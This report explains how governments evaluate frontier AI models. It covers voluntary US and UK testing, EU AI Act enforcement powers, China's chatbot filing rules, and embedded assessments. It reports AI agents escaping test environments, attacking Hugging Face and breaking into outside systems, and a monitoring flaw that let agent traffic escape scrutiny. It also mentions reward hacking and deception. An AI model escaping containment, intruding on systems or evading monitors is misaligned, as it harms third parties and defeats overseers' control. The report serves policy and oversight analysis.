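# Mandatory Government Evaluation of Frontier AI: Developer Participation, Self-Certification and Who Sets the Risk Limits

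## What does it mean for a government to evaluate an AI model?

When a government evaluates an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a public body, or someone working under its direction, runs structured tests to find out what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Britain and the United States both set up institutes for this work in November 2023. In both countries, developers (the companies that train the models and decide whether to release them) take part voluntarily. The European Union, China and several American states now have binding rules of some kind, and the United States Congress is debating whether to add federal ones. Much of that debate is about who must take part, whose tests count, who decides that a risk is too high, and what happens then.

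### Frontier models and what there is to test

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Because that standard shifts as the technology improves, lawmakers who need a fixed line usually draw it by the computing power ("compute") used in training, the developer's size, or some measured ability. Compute is popular because a developer knows the figure early and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, but it is still a proxy. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute says it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available. It used training compute as one way to identify them, and acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems.

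An evaluator can test a model's capabilities, its safeguards or its developer's practices, and people who argue about "testing AI" often mean different ones. Capabilities are what the model can do for someone determined to get the most out of it, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Safeguards are measures that keep users from reaching dangerous capabilities, such as training the model to decline certain requests. The developer's practices are how it guards the model against theft, monitors its use, handles incidents and follows its own safety policy. Examining these practices is closer to an audit than to a laboratory test, since the evaluator reads records and questions staff.

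The difference affects how results should be read. Evaluators measuring capabilities want safeguards reduced or removed, and American developers frequently provide models in that state, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of the US Commerce Department and houses the government's model-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A high score on such a model shows what someone could do with a stolen copy or after breaking the safeguards, not what an ordinary customer will get. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have dangerous knowledge that a new way around the refusals could expose. Neither test shows whether the company would notice this kind of misuse.

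### One evaluation from start to finish

When a developer has nearly finished a model that it expects to beat everything on the market, someone has to decide whether the model qualifies for evaluation. The developer knows the most about the model but may have reasons to place it just below the threshold, so the question of who should make that decision arises before any testing starts. A model can also qualify again after release, because the developer adds web search or because outsiders find a better way to make it act on its own. The AI Security Institute suggests further tests when this happens.

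The developer then notifies the government and gives it access to the model. This can mean the same interface that customers use, or a version without safeguards, along with engineers who can answer questions. The dispute over participation is about whether the developer may decline and, if not, how much it must hand over.

How much access evaluators have to a model affects what their tests can find. Evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, by rewording prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, or connecting it to software tools. An evaluator who cannot do these things may record a low score for a capable model. The institute admits it is still far from being able to claim that it draws out as much ability as a motivated attacker would. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and even weaker when the evaluator had little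 access.

Evaluators test models in several ways. The cheapest is an automated test, in which the evaluator asks the model a set of questions and another language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a task with many steps. A common version is "capture the flag", in which the model must find something hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, either by following a set scenario or by starting from an open goal such as making a lot of money. The most laborious method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search.

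The institute arranges these methods in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, evaluators spend another week or two on manual work. A serious finding at that stage leads to full red teaming and perhaps uplift studies, which can take several weeks. At the time of writing, the institute called this scheme a work in progress and left open how often a light test misses problems that a heavier one would catch.

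Evaluation methods have also lagged behind products. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the final booking was correct, so they would miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

Developers run these kinds of tests themselves. The dispute over self-certification is whether a developer's own formal statement should be enough, or whether an outsider must repeat or check the work. The AI Security Institute argues that an outsider can verify a company's claims without a conflict of interest, and that a state body can bring national security expertise that a company lacks. But it also thinks the science is too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a model is safe. If it is right, a developer's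 own tests can hardly do so either.

The evaluator then reports its findings. A developer can use them to repair a safeguard before launch, and officials can use them to prepare. The public learns of the findings only if someone publishes them.

To turn a test score into a risk assessment, an estimate of how likely and how severe the harms are, an analyst has to work out how the ability would lead to harm, who would use it and what defences stand in the way. Whether that risk is acceptable is a separate judgement, called the risk decision, and two officials who agree on every number can still disagree about it. The institute's long-term aim is to settle part of this in advance by defining capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger some action, and the test results that count as crossing each one. A risk threshold goes further and states the likelihood and severity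 of harm beyond which the risk is unacceptable. People disagree about who should write risk thresholds and whether anyone can.

An evaluation may or may not lead to action. The developer may release the model, delay it, strengthen its safeguards or restrict who can use it. A government could order any of these if it has the legal power, but otherwise it can only advise. That power to act is already disputed in the United States. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts how the administration blocked or delayed particular models in 2026 with its own testers only peripherally involved.

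### The voluntary American system

Those testers work at CAISI. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But a core function, evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

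On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Five developers were now participating. Meta, which later signed the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, was not among them. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow classified work, and specialists from other agencies can take part. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so developers do hand over models before release without a legal duty to do so. It is harder to judge how thorough the tests were, because the announcement does not list the models or the results, and Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

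The office is small. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15m, with $10m from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year $10m loan. It has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The office was therefore renamed CAISSI, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main contact for testing. Nearly everything written about the office before then calls it CAISI.

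The centre's independence has also come into question. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. NIST has still issued guidance from the renamed centre on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The centre's legal position was already weak before these events, because no statute sets out its responsibilities and nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally obliged to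 act on its findings.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a separate channel. The director of the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, uses classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners", early users whom the government helps to select. The public launch may come later. The order does not mention CAISI, although it gives the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, a consulting role.

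Under one clause, the order does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress can still legislate, but no agency can use the order as legal authority for a compulsory test.

The length of the window was disputed. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. The British tiers give a rough idea of how much testing fits into 30 days. If the automated tests and the manual work that follows both run to full length, they can take four weeks in total, so a model with troubling results would reach the deepest tests just as the time ran out.

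By the 1 August deadline, officials had finished the voluntary framework that the order called for. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

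### The British counterpart

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was also called the "AI Safety Institute" until February 2025. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. The two ratios seem to use different figures for CAISI's funding, $15m with the loan and $10m without it, and both imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80m to $90m a year.

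Even so, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers. It has influence because its work informs regulation, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer also points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Developers write those documents, and CAISI may report its findings privately, so the comparison covers only visible results. It still suggests that a well-funded evaluator can do useful work without compulsion while developers are willing to cooperate, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer refused.

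### The position in December 2026

Near the end of 2026, no US federal law required developers to submit frontier models for government evaluation. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found several rival bills and drafts circulating in Congress, with no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law. Lawmakers also had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules. The administration relied on its voluntary accord, whose signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

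Democrats control both chambers of the new Congress, which sits from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster under present rules, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. A compulsory scheme would need some Republican votes in the Senate, and many more in both chambers if he vetoed it. Some Republicans may be willing. A cross-party House caucus on AI safety started in November with more than two dozen members. It was less clear which committee would handle a bill, as some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

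## Where is government evaluation already compulsory, and how does it work?

The European Union and China already have compulsory evaluation in some form, while the US Congress is still debating it. In the EU, developers assess their own models, and the authorities may step in and test them. In China, a company must meet official pass marks before it can offer a chatbot to the public. Such duties are rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which excludes the United States and China, found that only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. US state laws rely mostly on what developers publish about themselves.

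### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The Act calls the developers of these models "providers". It sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others.

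Developers of these models must run evaluations, including adversarial tests (red teaming). They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

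The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under the Commission's text of *Article 91*, it can demand the technical documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the Commission, can also ask it to send such a request.

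*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit. It may do so only to check whether a developer complies, when the documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The phrase "in particular" means that the Office can act without an alert. But nothing requires it to evaluate a model, even after a new release or a worrying test score, so a developer could release several frontier models without the Office ever testing one.

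If the Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* lets it request measures. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled, and the article does not repeat the evaluation condition for these measures. If the developer offers its own commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

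Although these are called requests, *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for failing to comply. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500m. A company can be fined for withholding access to a model even if the model is harmless. The British and American institutes have no such penalty.

### Access, experts and the developer's rights

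The Act left the details of evaluations to later rules, which the Commission adopted just before its powers began. These rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, are dated 20 July 2026 and came into force on 10 August.

It lets the Commission ask for much more access than customers have, including a model's source code, its weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy), the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, and all the access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that interfere with a proper evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators did, because a developer could otherwise use them to learn the test questions and prepare the next version for them.

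The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must state in a formal decision what it wants, on what conditions and by when.

The Commission can use outside experts for testing. It normally finds them through an open call and may draw up a standing list from the applicants, but it can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule an expert out. A strict ban would have been hard to apply because many people with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission must consider the objection, but it needs very clear proof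 before it may end an appointment on that ground.

A developer facing a fine has more rights. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can then see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A small group of named outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full file, but may not share it with the company. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and the period is paused while a court case is pending. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

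If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before any of these steps, based on a first impression that the developer has broken the rules. The regulation expressly includes keeping a model off the market among these measures. The Commission can therefore stop a release, but only when it already has grounds to suspect a breach.

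### The Code of Practice

Most of the daily work of compliance takes place under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The Code translates the Act's broad duties into practical steps. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. According to Arab 48, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

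Under the safety chapter, each developer writes its own framework for managing systemic risk. The developer identifies the risks its models could pose and sorts them into tiers, usually by what a model can do. It then sets its own acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a risk is low enough to go ahead. The chapter requires the developer to justify these criteria and leave a safety margin, but sets no common limit. The developer tests each model, compares the results with its criteria and decides whether to release it. It sends the AI Office its framework and a report on the model, which includes the evaluation results and the reasons for its decision. The Office can question the report, but the developer does not have to wait for approval.

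The developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. It does not need them if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it looked early enough and found none who were suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The second exception is there because such evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage of them does not hold up a release.

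In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, called outside testing an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models. The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not say that an outsider has to do them. The more specific rule on outside testing, with its exceptions, is in the Code, so a company that had not signed it could argue that good internal testing was enough.

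The result is self-assessment with official testing held in reserve. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes a similar approach. The Commission's first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which had already been going on for a year when its formal powers took effect. The AI Office uses those powers when the dialogues fall short. Signing the Code also has a legal benefit, since the Commission must take a developer's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

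Critics doubt that this gives the authorities enough control. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office is enforcing rules whose key terms the companies still partly define. A developer decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and does not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. In an open letter, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

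When the Commission investigates systemic risk, it can form its own view of the danger and does not have to accept the developer's criteria. But neither Article 92 nor Article 93 sets a numerical limit on risk, and a developer that has met its own published criteria can cite them as a definite standard in a dispute.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission first used its powers within a month, after incidents that summer involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports.

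The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

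The Commission sent two sets of questions. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission has not named. It asked how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The other set dealt with copyright and went to more than 30 companies. News reports sometimes attach that figure to the safety questions, overstating how many developers received them.

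It is less clear how binding these letters were. They were titled "Simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that nobody has to answer a "simple" request under another part of the Act, which covers certain AI systems. But for general-purpose models, Article 91 requires an answer, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to give one. Euractiv reports that in practice the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying. The question has not yet mattered much, because every company had replied by early November, Virkkunen said in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

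On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, whether they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. Both companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious problem for a system that depends on developers' reports, because an honest company can still leave out an incident it has not noticed.

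The Office also has a tool for whistleblowers to send it information. Since 31 July, businesses that build on a general-purpose model have been able to report suspected breaches by its developer through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was studying the replies.

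The Commission has not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, and it is still building the means to carry one out. It was working on its own secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The AI Office invited experts, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* dated 27 November, to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The workshop's questions include who should qualify as an evaluator, what evaluators should see and when a company may withhold their findings.

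### Does the Act cover models before release?

The summer's incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described another possible argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act has exemptions for research. Punto Informatico expects the broad reading of the Act to lead to the first court battles.

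The outcome affects evaluation as well as fines. Some duties clearly begin before release, since developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But if the Commission generally does not act on models until release, its compulsory tests will come later than many of the voluntary American and British ones. The power to block a release in an emergency would help only if the Commission already had evidence that the model was dangerous, and it would have to get most of that evidence from the developer.

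### China's filing procedure

China requires a check before launch, but for a different kind of product and harm. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to services open to the public. The columnist Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A typical example is a chatbot that anyone can use. The measures don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

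The pass marks come from a technical standard of February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard. The company, or an assessor it hires, draws up a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. Reviewers check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and 90% must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96% must be acceptable.

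Officials test the models themselves rather than relying only on the company's results. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that local branches of the regulator were putting batches of questions to models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, and reviewing their training data and safety procedures. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked competitors for advice and passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months. This is one company's experience from the early days of the system. The regulator's published lists of accepted services don't show how many others it delayed or rejected.

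These tests have little to do with catastrophic risk. They measure what a chatbot says to ordinary users, not whether a determined attacker could use it to break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. A 90% pass mark also allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive content but not for working instructions to make a pathogen. Carvao says more broadly that Chinese review is closely tied to information control and censorship, even if China and the United States share the concern that action after release may come too late.

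Some experts in China are interested in testing for more serious dangers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Zeng works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, also chairs the EU's scientific panel. Experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report. Its recommendations do not change what companies have to file.

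### The two systems compared

China and the EU both start with the company's own tests. China sets the pass marks centrally, and companies must meet them before launch. The EU lets each frontier developer set its own risk criteria and launch when it judges that it has met them, but keeps the power to investigate and intervene. China's approach is easier to apply because officials can count unacceptable answers. The EU is dealing with rarer and more severe harms, for which no agreed pass mark exists.

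| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Participation** | Developers must answer information requests and give access if the Commission decides to evaluate. There is no routine official test. | Companies offering covered public services must complete an assessment and file before launch. |
| **Self-certification** | The developer assesses its own model, usually with outside evaluators under the Code. The Commission can check. | The company or a hired assessor tests first. Officials can run their own tests before accepting the filing. |
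| **Thresholds** | Training compute above 10^25 operations normally brings in the stricter duties. The developer sets the acceptable level of risk. | Public reach and influence decide who files. The state sets percentage pass marks for content. |
| **Consequences** | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and orders to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. | A covered service cannot properly launch until it has completed the filing. |

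## Must the developer take part, and what must it hand over?

American developers can drop their agreements with CAISI at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, and the centre has no power to compel disclosure or delay a release. Several bills in Congress would make some cooperation mandatory, as the EU already has. The bills differ in what they would require, because taking part in an evaluation involves several separate duties.

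### What taking part involves

The developer first has to notify the government that a model is coming. Evaluators need time to prepare tests and set up secure computers, and without notice they may hear about a model on the day it goes on sale. Giving notice is a small burden for a developer, although launch dates are commercially sensitive.

The next duty, giving access to the model, is the hardest to define because access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the weights.

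Documents cover what evaluators cannot learn by testing, such as what data went into training, which tests the developer has already run and how it monitors misuse. They also save evaluators from repeating work. But an evaluator who has documents without access to the model must rely on the company's word for most of what the documents contain.

Evaluators also need answers from staff. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, worked at OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026 to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had to ask how the company had put together the data they were analysing, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. If OpenAI had sent only the first set of files, the investigators would have had a less complete picture and might not have known it.

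After the tests, the developer may have to reply to the findings in writing. The reply records which findings the developer accepts and what it promises to do, but does not force it to change anything. Officials can check those promises when the developer's next model arrives.

The last possible duty is to delay the release, either for a fixed period or until the evaluators have finished. Without this duty, a developer could hand over a model one day and launch it the next. The duty only delays the release, so once the delay ends, the developer may be free to release the model however bad the results were.

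Lawmakers can define access by listing what the developer must provide or by stating what the access is for. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, took the second approach in a framework she published in October. Developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This approach can cover new testing methods, but developers can dispute what access evaluators need. A list is easier to enforce but becomes outdated sooner.

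### What each level of access can show

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What the evaluator still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Public interface** | What customers can get the model to do, and how easily they can get round its refusals | What the model could do without its safeguards, and whether it failed a task or a hidden filter stopped it |
| **Version with safeguards removed** | A better estimate of the model's dangerous capabilities | How well the safeguards on the finished product work |
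| **Weights in a secure setting** | How much more the model can do after further training, and what happens inside it as it works | How the company monitors its users and its own AI agents |
| **Employee-like access inside the company** | How monitoring, permissions and security work in practice | Rare failures that do not occur during the visit, and anything the company withholds or has failed to record |

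A full evaluation often needs more than one form of access. Charnock and colleagues report that most outside evaluators have worked through an interface, sometimes with safeguards removed. An evaluator with the weights can also train the model on dangerous tasks to see how quickly it improves, or study its activations, the internal signals it produces while working out an answer. This helps with the problem of elicitation, since a low score means more if the evaluator has tried harder to raise it. But access to the weights also makes a security failure more damaging, because an intruder who took over that access could steal the weights, remove safety controls or plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

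An evaluator that has a model's weights still learns little about the company. In March 2026 METR tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. It found that changing one setting made the company's software misclassify the agents' traffic, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator could not have found the flaw by questioning the model, because it was in the surrounding software.

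### What the government can test without the developer

Some evaluations need no cooperation from the developer. Many Chinese developers and some American ones publish their models' weights. A government laboratory can download a copy, run it on its own computers and train it further. The developer cannot see the test questions or cut off access there.

CAISI has evaluated Chinese models on this basis. In September 2025, for example, it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, covering performance, cost and security. It did not need DeepSeek's agreement, and an American duty to engage would have been hard to enforce against a company in China. For open-weight models from abroad, testing without the developer's help may be the only realistic option.

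The drawback is that evaluators can start only when the weights are public, and by then nobody can recall every copy. Evaluators can still use a worrying result to warn users and help defenders prepare. Results from the downloaded copy also may not apply to the developer's own chatbot, which might have extra filters.

When a developer sells access to a model without publishing its weights, evaluators can buy access like anyone else. They can measure what the product does and try to get it to do things it is meant to refuse. But the developer can alter the model between tests, limit the number of questions per account, or close the account. It can also read the questions, unless it has agreed not to.

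Evaluators cannot test an unreleased closed model without the developer's cooperation. They also cannot see how a company uses its models internally, although developers increasingly rely on their most capable ones to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. They can check from outside whether a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards, but not whether the company noticed it or anyone reviewed the alert. A duty to engage therefore adds most for closed models before release and for what happens inside the company.

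### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, make the fullest case for conducting assessments inside the developer. Their September 2026 paper proposes "embedded assessments" with access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, similar to the embedded evaluations that the AI Office is exploring.

They argue that many risks depend on how a developer uses and controls its models, which tests through an outside interface cannot show. A developer could build a replica of its systems for remote evaluators, but the real systems change constantly, and the evaluators could not easily tell whether the replica was accurate. Working on site also makes deep access safer, because sensitive material can stay on the company's machines. On-site evaluators can ask follow-up questions the same day, and they already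 know the systems if an incident happens.

The authors want these assessments to cover at least three areas. The first is how the company monitors its own AI agents. Evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether someone acts on the flags.

Evaluators would next examine security controls and permissions, checking what internal agents are allowed to access and testing whether the agents can get around those limits.

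The third area is alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Evaluators would look for deception or "reward hacking", in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They would also judge whether current training methods are likely to keep working on more capable models. Inspecting today's systems can only partly answer that question, because it requires a forecast.

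The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Each report would give the scope, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would see the report before publication and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redactions affected the conclusions.

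The developer would then publish its own response, stating which recommendations it intended to adopt and how. A named senior employee would be responsible for this. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and to the government if those channels failed. Under the proposal, regular visits, with extra ones after incidents, could temporarily substitute for continuous work where that is not yet possible.

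A quarterly report is poorly suited to a release three weeks away. Embedded evaluators might raise a problem sooner, but someone would still have to test the new model before launch. The paper also acknowledges that few organisations can do embedded work, and that it may draw staff away from pre-release testing.

So far the evidence comes from two short pilots. At Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the monitoring systems and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had six days. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The pilots show that a small team can find real problems quickly, but they were too short to show whether evaluators would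 remain independent after a year of working alongside the people they assess.

Since then, chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have committed to admitting embedded evaluators. The companies would still agree the terms themselves. The paper mentions the option of an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would have most reason to use it when the findings were bad.

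### The case for a legal duty

A developer can leave a voluntary agreement at any time, including when evaluation is most needed. The Next Web points out that a company could discover a dangerous capability, decline to submit the model and legally release it anyway. It also suggests that companies cooperate partly to head off legislation. If so, years of good cooperation would not prove that a law is unnecessary, because companies might cooperate less if the threat of legislation faded.

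A developer that continues to take part can still limit evaluators' access. It can provide an early version of the model, leave out a tool that customers will have, or allow too little time. Evaluators may not realise what is missing. Giving them a legal right to ask for more, with a penalty for false or incomplete answers, would make limiting access riskier for the developer.

The voluntary system also penalises the companies that cooperate most. A developer that gives evaluators access risks bad publicity and lawsuits over what they find, while a competitor that refuses avoids both. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could reduce the number of developers willing to take part and the depth of access they allow. If every frontier developer had the same duty to take part, none would gain an advantage by refusing.

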